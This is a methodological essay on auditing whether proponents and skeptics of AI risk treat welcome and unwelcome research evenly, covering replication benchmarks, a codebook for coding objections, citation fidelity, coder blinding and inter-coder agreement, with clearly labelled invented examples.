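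Six doctoral students, including liberals, moderates and conservatives, and 511 American adults recruited online rated the political slant of each original abstract. They used a five-point scale from liberal to conservative, with a separate category for research with no political content (Singal, 2019, *Has the liberal bias in psychology contributed to the replication crisis?*). The students rated one study, in which white participants distanced themselves from Black people for fear of seeming racist, as liberal-leaning. They rated another, in which people with secrets judged hills to be steeper, as moderate.

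Liberal and conservative findings were equally likely to replicate, whatever the politics of the rater. But Reinero and colleagues found modest evidence that findings with a strong slant in either direction replicated less often than others. In the preprint that Singal describes, strongly slanted findings were 34% less likely to replicate when students rated the slant and 6% less likely when online raters did, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. If the effect also holds for AI risk, the results that most clearly favor either camp could be less likely to replicate than neutral ones. Each camp would then have good reason to question these results, whether or not they support its own view.

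Sanchez (2022), in *Political slant of psychological research does not appear to affect study replicability*, reports that the researchers acknowledged two limits. They could use only studies that someone had already tried to replicate, and "liberal" and "conservative" may be too broad to capture people's views. An audit with two camps has a similar problem, because a rater may worry about AI helping people build weapons but think it absurd that AI would seize power by itself.

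Narrower questions leave raters less to interpret. *Datasets from a research project examining the role of politics* describes a project in which thousands of people read social psychology abstracts. They assessed whether each abstract tried to explain conservatives more than liberals and whether it showed conservatives in a more negative light, rather than judging its overall slant. For AI risk, the auditor could ask about one premise at a time, such as whether a finding suggests that supervising AI is harder for people.

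The auditor should also report each camp's ratings separately, because an overall average can hide a disagreement. In this invented example, scores run from −2 to 2, where a positive score means that a finding supports the proponents' position and a negative score means that it supports the skeptics'.

| Finding | Average from proponents | Average from skeptics | Overall average | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
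| A | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.3 | Welcome to proponents |
| B | −1.2 | −1.6 | −1.4 | Welcome to skeptics |
| C | 1.4 | −1.4 | 0 | Claimed by both |
| D | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | Neutral |

Findings C and D have the same overall average, but each camp thinks C helps its own side, while neither thinks D matters much. Results like C need a separate class. They can't count toward selection asymmetry, because neither camp has a reason to avoid them, but they can count toward treatment asymmetry if the citing passage makes clear whether its author is using the result or arguing against it.

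The auditor should set the boundaries between classes before seeing the ratings. In this example, a finding could count as welcome to a camp only if the raters from both camps gave it an average of at least 0.5 in that camp's favor. The auditor could then check the result by moving the boundary to 1 or 0.25.

### Rating quality

The quality benchmark is an outside rating of how sound each study is. Replication outcomes are the obvious place to start, and researchers published results from several large replication projects in 2026.

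Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioral sciences*, tried to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. They obtained a statistically significant result in the same direction for 55.1% of the claims, or 49.3% when they weighted each paper equally. Where they could express the effects as correlations, the median fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

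The success rate depends heavily on what counts as success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 measures and got success rates for papers ranging from 28.6% to 74.8%. Suppose an original study finds a correlation of 0.25 and a replication with 1,000 people finds 0.10. The replication is statistically significant and in the same direction, so it succeeds by that measure. But its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.16, which excludes the original estimate, so it fails by a measure that requires effects of similar size. If the auditor could choose the measure for each study, the benchmark would be as open to bias as the essays. The auditor should choose one measure in advance and repeat the analysis with another.

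A failed replication doesn't settle whether the original result was right, so it is better to record how precise the replication was and how closely it followed the original than to label each result "true" or "false."

Most imported studies will have no replication to record. Tyner and colleagues started with 1,500 eligible papers but completed replications for only 164, selected partly by cost and by who was available. Many candidates for the AI-risk list, including the works by Kremer, Ostrom and Bloom, also appeared outside the years the project covers. The overall rate of about half can't substitute for a missing replication, because it doesn't show whether a particular study would replicate.

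*Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* (Brodeur, Mikola and Cook, 2024) reports a large team's re-examination of 110 papers from leading economics and political science journals. The team mostly tested whether the original data and code gave the reported results, and whether those results held up under other reasonable analyses of the data. More than 85% of the papers passed the first test in full. The lower rates that Tyner and colleagues found are compatible with this, because getting the same answer from new data is much harder than getting it from the same data. Re-examining the original data would suit the work of Bloom and colleagues, whose findings rest on historical records. The benchmark should keep the two kinds of evidence in separate columns, or economics will look sounder than psychology merely because it faced an easier test.

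If a study hasn't been replicated, the auditor can ask methodologists who don't write about AI to rate its design. They would see only the methods section, so they couldn't reward a study for reaching a conclusion they like. They could score the sample, the measurements, the comparison group and whether the researchers committed to their analysis in advance.

Some relevant information appears only in the results. Reinero and colleagues found that the statistical robustness of the original study consistently predicted whether it replicated. A separate analyst could therefore record the size and precision of each effect and pass them on without revealing its direction.

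Famous studies are hard to disguise. Any psychologist will recognize the Linda problem from a description of the task, so each methodologist should guess the study's finding after rating it. The auditor should then check whether those who guessed correctly gave different scores. Methods also differ too much for one checklist. Ostrom's case studies would score zero for random assignment, although nobody could have randomly assigned villages to manage a pasture for 300 years. Methodologists should compare case studies with other case studies and experiments with other experiments, and they don't need to score theorems this way.

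To test the ratings, the auditor can also have the methodologists score studies whose replication outcomes the auditor knows and they don't. If the studies they rate highly didn't replicate more often than the rest, their scores shouldn't stand in for replications. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) describes related work on how well people and machines can predict which studies will replicate. That work is part of the same program as the replications by Tyner and colleagues.

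Relevance needs a separate rating from soundness. The evidence that campaign contact rarely changes votes is unusually strong, but an author can accept all 49 experiments and still doubt that we can learn much from them about an AI that talks to one engineer for a month. A combined score for the study would be middling, and the auditor would no longer know whether an objection was about soundness or relevance.

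## Coding caveats and objections

Once the auditor has labeled the documents and had the studies rated, coders can record what each author writes about each study. They first have to find the passages, which is harder in essays than in journal articles because essayists often skip formal references. One essayist may hyperlink the words "people trust machines too much" to an experiment, another may mention "the famous Linda problem", and writers on game theory routinely refer to Nash equilibrium without citing John Nash.

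### Finding the passages

The auditor starts with reference lists, notes and hyperlinks, then searches the text for each listed study's authors, title and nicknames. A familiar phrase such as "It's a prisoner's dilemma" counts as a citing passage if the author draws a conclusion from the model, for example that companies will cut corners on safety, but not if the author only means a hard choice.

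A passage about a cited study can be longer than a sentence. Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens (2025), in *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation*, mention earlier research that found 83% of citation contexts in academic papers fit into one sentence. The other 17% matter a lot here, because an author may report a result in one sentence and attack it in the next. Sarol, Ming and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications*, gave their annotators the whole paragraph around each citation and let them mark several sentences or part of one. An AI-risk audit could do the same and then combine all the passages about one study in a document into a single record, since an essayist may praise an experiment on page 2 and qualify it on page 9.

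To estimate how many passages the search misses, two people can separately read a random sample of documents in full. Suppose the first reader finds 90 passages and the second finds 80, with 72 in common. The second reader found 72 of the first reader's 90, or 80%, so her 80 passages are probably about 80% of the total, which would be about 100. If the search found 75 of the 98 passages that the readers found between them, it misses about a quarter. The true total will be higher if some mentions are so indirect that both readers tend to overlook them.

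The auditor should calculate this rate for each camp. If the search finds 90% of proponents' passages but only 60% of skeptics', it has probably missed many of the skeptics' passing mentions, which rarely contain caveats. The skeptics would then look more careful than they are. In that case, the auditor should widen the search terms and rerun the search on every document.

### The codebook

All the examples in this codebook except the last use the same invented experiment, in which 120 students worked with a computer adviser and 70% kept following its advice after it began making obvious mistakes. The last example is about a game-theory model.

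| Code | Definition | Decision rule | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare citation | The author reports or uses the result and states no limit. | Use only if no other code applies to this study anywhere in the document. | "People follow a computer even when it is plainly wrong." |
| Neutral caveat | The author states a limit but doesn't use it to discount the result. | Use if the result keeps its full weight in the argument. | "In an experiment with 120 students, most followed bad advice." |
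| Replication objection | The author claims that the result has failed, or would fail, when someone repeats the study. | The author must say or clearly imply that the result wouldn't recur. Record "has failed" and "would fail" separately. | "A larger team ran the experiment again and found nothing." |
| External-validity objection | The author denies that the result carries over to the case at hand. | The complaint must concern a difference between the people or setting studied and those in the argument. | "Students earning course credit are no guide to trained operators." |
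| Design or measurement objection | The author denies that the study showed what it claims, even for its own participants. | The complaint must still make sense if nobody wants to generalize. | "They couldn't check the advice, so following it doesn't prove they trusted it." |
| Use objection | The author faults what someone else concludes from the study, not the study. | The passage must attribute a conclusion to another person or group and reject it. | "It's a good experiment, but it never tested whether training helps, as its fans claim." |
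| Assumption objection | The author denies that the assumptions of a formal model hold in the case at hand. | Use only for theorems and other formal results. | "The model assumes that rivals can see each other's moves, and AI companies can't." |

Mentions of small samples often confuse coders. "Only 120 people took part" is a design objection if the author gives it as a reason for doubt, and a replication objection if the author adds that the result was a fluke that wouldn't recur. If the author gives the number only to describe the experiment, it is a neutral caveat.

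The use objection needs its own code because a coder could otherwise mistake an author defending a study from misuse for one attacking it. If the author also explains why the result doesn't carry over to AI, the coder adds an external-validity objection.

Coders can give a passage as many codes as apply. Sarol and colleagues gave each citation only one label, using a fixed order of seriousness to choose when several applied. That keeps totals simple, but here it would hide an external-validity objection whenever the author also made a replication objection.

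Coders also need a rule for separating one objection from the next. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026), a study of peer reviews, treats one problem that needs one fix as one critique. For each critique, a language model recorded a quotation from the review, a one-sentence paraphrase and a category. A published experiment can't be fixed, so an audit could instead count each reason to discount a result as one objection. Under this rule, "they were students, and the task lasted ten minutes" contains two objections, but a second sentence about the participants being students would not add a third. The main analysis should still measure only whether a study drew any objection, or long-winded authors would count for more. The quotation and paraphrase are worth keeping so that anyone who doubts a code can check it.

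For each objection, coders record three more things:

- **Strength:** whether the author gives the result less weight or dismisses it altogether.
- **Specificity:** whether the author names a flaw in the study or expresses a general doubt, such as "psychology has a replication crisis".
- **Place:** whether the objection is in the main text or a note.

A general doubt counts as an objection to a particular study only if the author connects the two. Otherwise, one sentence doubting psychology in an introduction would count as an objection to every experiment the essay cites. The coder can record such a sentence once, for the whole document.

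Where a caveat appears matters because an author may state a result boldly in the text and qualify it in an endnote that few people read. Auditors would miss that qualification if they ignored notes, and would give it too much credit if they coded it the same as one in the text. Magazine essays seldom have notes, so auditors should compare the placement of caveats only within a genre.

### Objections to game theory

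A theorem can't fail to replicate, but a critic can deny that its assumptions hold. If an author claims the proof has a mistake, which should be rare, coders can record a design objection.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma from the previous section illustrates an assumption objection. With 3 points a round for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 5 for a lone defector, cooperating was worthwhile if the chance *p* of another round was at least 1/2. That threshold assumes each player always notices a defection and then defects forever.

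Suppose instead that a player notices each defection with probability *q*, either at once or never. Someone who defects in every round expects a total of *V* points:

*V* = 5 + *p*[*q*/(1 − *p*) + (1 − *q*)*V*]

The defector gets 5 points now. If the game continues and the other player has noticed, the defector gets 1 point a round from then on. If the other player hasn't noticed, the defector has the same prospects as before. Cooperating is worthwhile if 3/(1 − *p*) is at least *V*, which simplifies to *p* ≥ 1/(1 + *q*). The threshold is 1/2, as before, when players always notice (*q* = 1), and rises to 0.8 when they notice a quarter of the time.

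A critic who writes that AI companies can hide what they are training is questioning how far the original result applies, not its mathematics. The objection may be decisive or hardly matter, depending on how often companies catch each other.

Real people play laboratory games, so another team can repeat the experiments that Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled and get a different answer. Coders should therefore apply the replication code to them. The objection that students playing for a few dollars behave differently from chief executives is about external validity.

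Coders who treat theorems and experiments alike could find an asymmetry that isn't there. Suppose a camp cites 50 welcome results, 40 of them theorems and 10 experiments, and 50 unwelcome results, all experiments. It raises replication objections to 20% of the experiments in each group. That makes 2 objections to the 50 welcome results and 10 to the 50 unwelcome ones, an odds ratio of 6. If the auditor leaves out the theorems, the camp has objected to 2 of 10 welcome experiments and 10 of 50 unwelcome ones, and the odds ratio is 1.

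### Whether an objection is correct

Coders should record an author's objection even if they think it is foolish. If an essayist writes that an experiment failed to replicate when nobody has ever repeated it, the passage still contains a replication objection. A separate panel then decides whether the objection is correct, incorrect or impossible to settle.

Recording an objection and judging whether it is fair require different knowledge. A careful reader can tell from an essay that its author is dismissing a study because the participants were students. Judging whether the dismissal is fair requires knowing the study and the research on whether students differ from professionals. A coder who did both jobs might also overlook objections that seemed too weak to record, which an auditor most needs if a camp is using poor arguments against unwelcome results.

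Before seeing any essays, the panel can also list the fair objections to each finding. The auditor can then check whether an author who objects to the use of student participants in one experiment fails to mention it in another.

In law, a harmless error is a mistake that doesn't affect the outcome. *Citation accuracy, misinformation, and harmless error* (2025), a commentary on a review of 16 briefs that the American Psychological Association submitted to US courts, discusses this idea. An essayist who says that 100 students took part in an experiment when 120 did has made a harmless error. The panel should therefore record whether correcting a mistake would change the author's argument.

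### Overstating a finding

An author who handles objections evenly can still favor a welcome result by stating it more strongly than the study does. Coders therefore also record fidelity, which is how closely the passage matches the finding. They mark the passage as weaker than the study, the same, stronger, or a different claim. "Most students followed bad advice" matches the invented experiment, while "people can't help obeying machines" is stronger.

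In Sarol and colleagues' three-step process, annotators marked the text that discusses the cited article, found the matching sentences in that article, and compared the two. After the first step, an audit should also identify which claims the source is meant to support. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) points out that a citing sentence may combine several claims, including some that the author never meant the source to support. If an essay cites an experiment in the sentence "people obey machines, so nobody will stop a rogue AI," the experiment is meant to support only the first half. A coder who expected it to support the second half too would find exaggeration in almost every essay.

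Misreporting is common even in journals. Cobb, Crumly and colleagues (2024), in *The problem of miscitation in psychological science*, examined 3,347 citing claims in leading psychology journals and judged that about 19% left out crucial nuances or misrepresented the cited research. The rate was higher in a US government health report. Of its 154 citations to peer-reviewed studies, 31.2% were partly accurate and 20.1% were inaccurate, according to Bioethics Today's *Citation Accuracy in the Make America Healthy Again Report (MAHA)*.

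Sarol and colleagues found errors in 39% of citations, but they counted as errors cases where it was unclear what the author was citing or where the cited article was not the original source. Neither kind of error exaggerates a result, so the 39% figure isn't a good guide to how often authors overstate results.

The error rate also depends on whether the auditor divides by assertions or by references. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* estimates that 14.5% of cited assertions are inaccurate. The studies behind that estimate also give 0.241 errors per reference, a measure that earlier reviews often reported as if it were a percentage of assertions. The two figures differ because an author can use one reference for several assertions. In an essay with 10 references, 20 assertions and 3 errors, 15% of assertions are wrong, but there are 0.3 errors per reference. An AI-risk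 audit should divide by assertions, or an author who discusses one experiment at length will look less accurate than one who mentions it once.

Many citation errors have nothing to do with taking sides. *Cognitive biases and research miscitations* found a miscitation rate of 44.8% in a review of over 1,400 papers and suggests several mental habits that could contribute. People may remember the gist of a study but forget the details, confuse one source with another, or believe a claim because they have heard it often. Someone who remembers only the gist will probably leave out a finding's limits whether or not the finding is welcome. An auditor should therefore compare how often each camp overstates welcome and unwelcome findings. A camp that overstates 30% of both is careless, but it may be partisan if it overstates 30% of the welcome findings and only 5% of the unwelcome ones.

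#### Measuring fidelity by computer

Checking every claim against its source takes a long time, so auditors may want to automate it. Chen and colleagues used software to compare about 13 million pairs of sentences from citing and cited papers. The software selected citing sentences that report a finding from one source and end with a bracketed reference. It compared each with the sentences in the cited paper that state results or conclusions, scored each pair from 1 (completely different claims) to 5 (identical claims), and kept the highest score. Most scores were around 3.5.

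Authors were slightly less faithful when they cited work from another field, as most writers on AI risk do when they cite psychology, but the difference was only 0.03 points after adjustment for other factors. Chen and colleagues also found what they call a telephone effect. They compared papers that cited only the original source with papers from the same field and year that also cited an intermediary, another paper citing that source. Fidelity was 0.06 points lower in the second group, and lower still when the intermediary had been less faithful. If AI-risk authors borrow references from one another, their descriptions of a study may become less accurate in the same way. Both differences are small compared with the ordinary variation between citations, so they are weak evidence about any one essay.

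The score measures how much two sentences differ but not which one makes the stronger claim, so an author who understates a finding can score as low as one who exaggerates it. Chen and colleagues caution that a low score doesn't necessarily mean a miscitation. Their method would also miss the links and passing mentions that are common in essays.

When Sarol and colleagues tested GPT-4 in February 2024, it recognized accurate citations better than their best specialized model did but was worse at finding errors. Newer models may do better, but the auditor would need to test them on essays that people have already coded. Until a model passes that test, a low fidelity score is most useful for choosing which passages people should check first.

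### How often authors object

Explicit disagreement is rare in academic papers, though estimates differ about sixtyfold depending on what counts.

| Source | What counts | Documents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamers and colleagues | Sentences that match searches for disagreement or controversy | Over 4 million articles from all fields | 0.31% of citing sentences |
| Catalini and colleagues | Failure to replicate, disagreement or inconsistency with past work | 15,731 immunology articles | 2.4% of citations |
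| Liu and colleagues | Contradictory findings, competing methods and methods that the authors improve on | 1,746 papers on language processing | 19% of citations |

The lowest figure, 0.31%, comes from Lamers, Boyack and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Disagreement in the Scientific Literature*. They built 65 searches from words such as "contradict" and "controversy", had two coders check a sample of sentences from each, and kept the 23 searches in which both coders accepted at least 80% of the sentences. This removed most false matches but also lost real disagreements, so the figure is too low. The comparison between fields is more informative, with a rate of 0.61% in the social sciences and humanities and 0.06% in mathematics and computer science.

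For *The incidence and role of negative citations in science* (2015), Catalini, Lacetera and Oettl trained software on 15,000 citations that immunologists had classified, then used it to classify 762,355. Of those, 2.4% were negative, but 31% of the articles contained at least one negative citation. A reader could therefore come across criticism fairly often even though most citations aren't critical.

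The highest figure, from *Citing Less Critically* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), includes ordinary comparisons such as "our system is more accurate than theirs," which contrast two methods without finding a flaw in the other team's research.

None of these definitions matches the codebook. Catalini and colleagues would classify "Our findings differ from theirs" as negative, but it gives no reason to discount the other study. The auditor should run a pilot to learn how common objections are in AI-risk documents, since rare objections require a larger sample.

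Essays may contain more objections than papers because many are written to rebut someone. Lamers and colleagues note that scholars in many humanities fields conventionally frame an argument in opposition to earlier ones, and opinion writers often do the same. Journals also publish critical letters, which *The origin, consequence, and visibility of criticism in science* (2024) describes as one of the clearest forms of scientific criticism. An auditor should mark documents written as rebuttals, since a camp that wrote more of them would seem more critical in general.

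The effect of social distance is harder to predict. Catalini and colleagues suggest that criticizing a nearby colleague has social consequences, and an essayist who has never met the psychologists he cites doesn't face them. But they also found that negative citations came disproportionately from researchers in the same discipline and from people linked to the cited authors by past collaborations, perhaps because they knew the work well enough to see its faults. Essayists from other fields may not know it that well and so rely on general doubts or obvious complaints, such as the use of student samples.

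Writers' use of AI could also reduce the number of objections to cited work. Liu and colleagues removed citing sentences from papers and asked six language models to fill the gaps. Between 10.7% and 17.2% of the models' sentences were contrasting, compared with 19% of the originals. Only 35 to 51% of the contrasting originals got a contrasting replacement. The researchers gave the models just the neighboring sentences and a few facts about the paper, which often wouldn't have shown that the paper's author disliked the cited work. An existing criticism may well remain if the writer only asks a model to polish it. Still, if newer essays in both camps contain fewer objections, the reason may be that people wrote them with AI rather than that they have become less critical.

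### Coding an invented paragraph

In this paragraph, an invented skeptic discusses the adviser experiment and a second invented experiment, in which 58% of students stopped using an algorithm after watching it make several mistakes.

> Worriers like to cite the experiment in which people kept taking a computer's advice after it had gone wrong. But those people were students earning course credit, not power plant operators. Another experiment proved that people drop an algorithm as soon as it errs. It used students too, so perhaps professionals would be slower, but any manager will tell you the same thing. The prisoner's dilemma doesn't show that AI companies must race, because it assumes that they meet only once.

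The coder first identifies three imported studies. None has a formal reference, so an audit of reference lists would have missed them. Next, the coder writes down what the author attributes to each study: people keep following a faulty adviser, people abandon a faulty algorithm at once, and players who meet only once will defect (this last claim is only implied).

The second sentence contains an external-validity objection to the adviser experiment, in which the author names a flaw and dismisses the result. The sentence uses none of the words that Lamers and colleagues searched for, so a person or a more flexible program has to find the objection. "Worriers love the experiment" is mockery, but it isn't a use objection because the author doesn't say worriers draw the wrong conclusion. The author describes the result faithfully, since 70% of the students did keep following the advice.

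In the second experiment, only 58% of the students stopped using the algorithm, and they did so after several mistakes rather than "as soon as it errs". The coder therefore marks the author's claim as stronger than the study.

The fourth sentence, "Perhaps professionals would be slower," is the hard one to code because it looks like an external-validity objection. Under the codebook, it is a neutral caveat, because the author immediately sets it aside and still gives the result full weight. The coder should also flag it as an objection that the author raised and answered, so that the auditor can count such cases separately.

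The last sentence contains an assumption objection. The author names a specific assumption, that the companies meet only once, and uses it to dismiss the inference to a race.

| Study | Code | Strength | Specificity | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser experiment | External-validity objection | Dismisses the result | Named flaw | Same |
| Algorithm experiment | Neutral caveat, flagged as raised and answered | None | Named limit | Stronger |
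| One-shot prisoner's dilemma | Assumption objection | Dismisses the result | Named assumption | Same |

All the objections are in the main text. The coder doesn't record which results the author welcomes, because the analyst adds that later from the direction ratings.

The panel then considers whether the objections are correct. It might agree that companies meet repeatedly but point out that cooperation would still depend on how likely they are to catch each other cheating. It might also agree that students are a poor guide to trained operators, but that objection applies to both experiments.

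Whether this paragraph shows a double standard depends on how the flagged case is coded. If answered objections counted, the author would have raised one against each experiment. The codebook excludes them, which leaves only the objection to the unwelcome experiment. The auditor should commit to one rule before coding begins and report whether the other would change the result.

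## Choosing, blinding and checking the coders

In the invented paragraph about the faulty computer adviser, the result depended on whether the coder counted "perhaps professionals would be slower" as an objection. A coder who already thinks skeptics argue unfairly may decide such cases against them without noticing. A few such decisions can produce a false finding of treatment asymmetry.

Suppose a camp's documents contain 1,000 passages on welcome results and 1,000 on unwelcome ones, and the camp raises an objection in 10% of each group. The coders catch 90% of the real objections in both groups. They also wrongly see an objection in 2% of the objection-free passages on welcome results and 7% of those on unwelcome results.

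| | Welcome | Unwelcome |
|---|---|---|
| Passages with a real objection | 100 | 100 |
| Real objections that coders record | 90 | 90 |
| Passages without an objection | 900 | 900 |
| False objections that coders record | 18 | 63 |
| **Observed objection rate** | **10.8%** | **15.3%** |

The observed odds ratio is (153/847) ÷ (108/892), or about 1.5, even though the camp treated both kinds of result alike. This is close to the 1.51 in the salt study, and it occurs even though the coders classified 95% of the passages correctly.

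The same error rates distort the odds ratio more when objections are rare. If the camp objected to only 2.4% of results, the share of negative citations that Catalini and colleagues found in immunology, coder bias alone would produce an odds ratio of 2.3. If it objected to 40%, the odds ratio would be 1.1.

### Evidence from manifestos and medical trials

Knowing who wrote a text can change how people code it. For *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts* (2017), Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer gave ten coders 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos. They removed the party names, then randomly attributed each statement to one of four parties or to none. The coders judged whether each statement was positive or negative about immigration, or neutral or unclear.

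The coders rated a statement more favorably when they thought it came from the Greens, and less favorably when they thought it came from the far-right Freedom Party. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025), in *LLMs as annotators*, reanalyzed the data. Their coefficients imply that the Green label multiplied the odds of a more favorable rating by about 2.9 and that the Freedom Party label divided them by about 2.2. The labels of the two mainstream parties made no detectable difference. (The original abstract has coders *less* likely to call a statement anti-immigration when it carried the far-right label. This is probably a slip, since the coefficients point the other way.)

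The experiment also suggests that coders relied on the label when a statement was ambiguous, as the hardest passages in an audit are. A coder may read "the participants were students" as an attack if a well-known skeptic's name appears above it, but as a description if the author is unknown. Labels may affect coders less in an audit, because the experiment involved only ten people and asked about positions on a divisive issue rather than objections to studies.

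A similar problem occurs in randomized medical trials, where an assessor who knows which patients received the new treatment may see more improvement in them. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) analyzed 21 trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same outcome, such as whether a wound had healed. The unblinded assessments favored the treatment more in 15 of the trials. Across all 21, they exaggerated the odds ratio by an average of 36% (ratio of odds ratios 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), though individual trials varied widely.

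Where data were available, the two kinds of assessor agreed on a median of 78% of patients. They disagreed on 28% of patients in the treated groups and 16% in the control groups. In the median trial, reclassifying 3% of the patients would have removed the bias. As in the invented example, a few errors caused the bias because most of them were in the same direction.

Later evidence points to a smaller effect. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 47 studies of blinding. Three compared blinded and unblinded assessors within the same trials, and their combined ratio was 0.86, meaning that unblinded assessors exaggerated effects by 14%. One study that compared different trials, with statistical adjustment, found no exaggeration (1.04), but Pitre and colleagues have very little confidence in that estimate. The comparisons within trials are more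 convincing because both assessors judged the same patients.

The effect also depends on what the assessors judge. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (2016) reports practically no effect (1.01) in studies that mixed subjective and objective outcomes. Deciding whether an essayist means to discredit a study takes much more judgment than deciding whether a patient has died. If unblinded coders distorted an audit by the same factors as unblinded assessors did in the within-trial comparisons, a camp with no asymmetry would appear to have an odds ratio between 1.2 and 1.6.

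### What to hide, and what it costs

An auditor can hide four facts from the people who code objections: who wrote the passage, where it appeared, which camp the author belongs to, and whether the cited result helps that camp. Every method of hiding them also removes information a coder might need.

| Method | What it hides | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Redact names, venues, links and words such as "doomer" | Author, venue and some signs of camp | The coder may miss irony or a reference to an earlier dispute |
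| Replace the cited result with "[finding]" | Direction of the result | The coder can't judge whether the author overstates it |
| Paraphrase the passage in neutral language | Writing style | The person paraphrasing may lose or add an objection |
| Shuffle passages from different documents | An author's habits | The coder loses the rest of the argument |
| Use separate coders for direction and objections | The direction ratings | The auditor has to recruit and train more people |

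In their own review, Hróbjartsson and colleagues redacted the trial reports so that they could rate each trial's methods without knowing its results. They blanked out any table, graph or text in the PDFs that compared blinded with unblinded assessments. They report no case in which a rater saw the results by accident.

Essays are harder to redact because the argument runs through every sentence. The opening of the invented skeptic's paragraph might become:

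> [Some people] like to cite the experiment in which [finding]. But those people were students earning course credit, not power plant operators.

A coder can still see that the author denies that the result applies in another setting, so the passage gets the same code as before. But the coder no longer knows whether the students trusted the adviser too much or too little, which makes it harder to guess which camp would welcome the result. Other coders, who see the full passage and the study, then have to judge fidelity.

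This works less well for use objections. To recognize one, the coder has to know which conclusion the author rejects, and that conclusion often reveals the direction of the result. The auditor should leave the conclusion in and mark the passage, so that the analyst can repeat the analysis without the marked passages.

A neutral paraphrase can hide a writer's distinctive style from the coders, but whoever writes the paraphrase makes part of the coding decision. For example, dropping "only" from "only 120 students took part" can turn a design objection into a neutral caveat. Coding redacted originals is safer, with paraphrases used as a check on, say, 200 passages. If the odds ratio is closer to 1 for the paraphrased versions, either the original style was influencing the coders or the paraphrases lost real objections. Someone has to read the passages whose codes changed to find out which.

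Shuffling prevents a coder from forming an opinion of an author early in an essay and applying it to the rest. The auditor should combine all of a document's passages on a study into one record and shuffle these records rather than single sentences, so that an objection stays with the passage it qualifies.

Lost context can also affect the camps unequally. If skeptics tend to object through sarcasm and proponents through plain criticism, redaction will hide more of the skeptics' objections. The auditor can estimate this effect by giving a second group of coders a random subset of the complete documents and checking which objections only they find. The separate panel that judges objections should review these, because some will be real objections that redaction hid and others may be mistakes by coders who knew who the author was.

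### Checking whether the blinding worked

Coders may be able to identify an author's camp even from a carefully redacted passage. Proponents may write more about deceptive machines and skeptics more about hype, and a coder who follows the debate may recognize a famous sentence. After coding each passage, coders should therefore guess the author's camp and whether the cited result was welcome to that camp, and the audit should report how often they guessed correctly.

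If half the passages come from each camp, coders who can't tell the camps apart will guess a passage's camp correctly about half the time. Suppose the coders instead guess correctly for 140 of 200 passages, or 70%. If they knew the camp for a share *k* of the passages and guessed at random for the rest, then *k* + (1 − *k*)/2 = 0.7, so *k* is 0.4 and the blinding failed for about 40% of the passages.

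The auditor could compare the odds ratio in passages where coders correctly guessed the author's camp with the ratio in the other passages. A difference wouldn't prove that the coders were biased, because a blatant attack on an unwelcome study makes the author's camp easy to guess and is also a real objection.

A randomized test avoids that problem. Like Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer, the auditor can take a few hundred passages and label each one at random as the work of a proponent, a skeptic or an unnamed author. If coders find more objections to the same kind of result under one label than under another, the label is influencing them. The auditor should tell the coders beforehand that some labels will be false. That warning may make them more careful than usual, so the test could understate their bias.

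The auditor can test whether the direction of a finding biases coders by giving them pairs of invented passages that differ only in the finding. In one, most students follow bad advice, and in the other, most reject it. Both contain the same remark that the participants were students. Because the auditor wrote the remark, the auditor knows its correct code and can estimate how often coders mistake it for an objection in each version.

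Those estimates make a correction possible:

true rate = (observed rate − false-objection rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-objection rate)

For the unwelcome passages in the first example, this is (0.153 − 0.07) ÷ (0.90 − 0.07), which gives the correct 10%. But if the 7% came from 7 false objections in 100 test passages, the coders' real false-objection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 14%, which would put the corrected rate anywhere from 14% down to 2%. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* (2021) goes further and says that no analysis can reliably correct such bias once it has entered a trial. An auditor should use the test passages mainly to detect bias, and rely on blinding to prevent it.

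### Measuring agreement

An audit needs at least two coders for each passage to show how much the codes depend on who assigned them. Political scientists have often worked without this check. Mikhaylov, Laver and Benoit (2012), in *Coder reliability and misclassification in the human coding of party manifestos*, point out that in the Comparative Manifesto Project, a widely used source on party positions, nearly every manifesto was coded only once, by one person.

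The simplest measure is the percentage of passages on which two coders agree, but it can be misleading. If objections are rare, two coders can say "no objection" almost every time and seldom differ. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by comparing the disagreement that occurred with the amount that chance would produce:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Suppose two coders read 100 passages. Both record an objection in 8 passages, both record none in 84, and they disagree about the remaining 8. The observed disagreement is 8/100, or 0.08.

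The coders together gave 200 answers, 24 "objection" and 176 "no objection". The chance that two of those answers drawn at random would differ is 2 × (24/200) × (176/199), or about 0.212. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.08/0.212, or 0.62.

*Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024), the preprint of Vallejo Vera and Driggers's study, cites Klaus Krippendorff's guideline that an alpha above 0.8 is satisfactory and one below 0.67 is poor. By that standard, these coders need a clearer codebook or more practice, even though they agreed on 92% of the passages. Correcting for chance agreement makes an even clearer difference when one coder is careless. If one coder found 12 objections and the other marked "no objection" every time, they would agree on 88% of the passages, but alpha would be about −0.06.

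A high alpha shows that the coders agree, not that they are right. Suppose two coders from the same camp share the bias in the first example and record the same false objections, 18 in the welcome passages and 63 in the unwelcome ones. Their alpha is 1, and the false odds ratio is still 1.5. A third coder with the same outlook would make the result look more reliable without making it more accurate.

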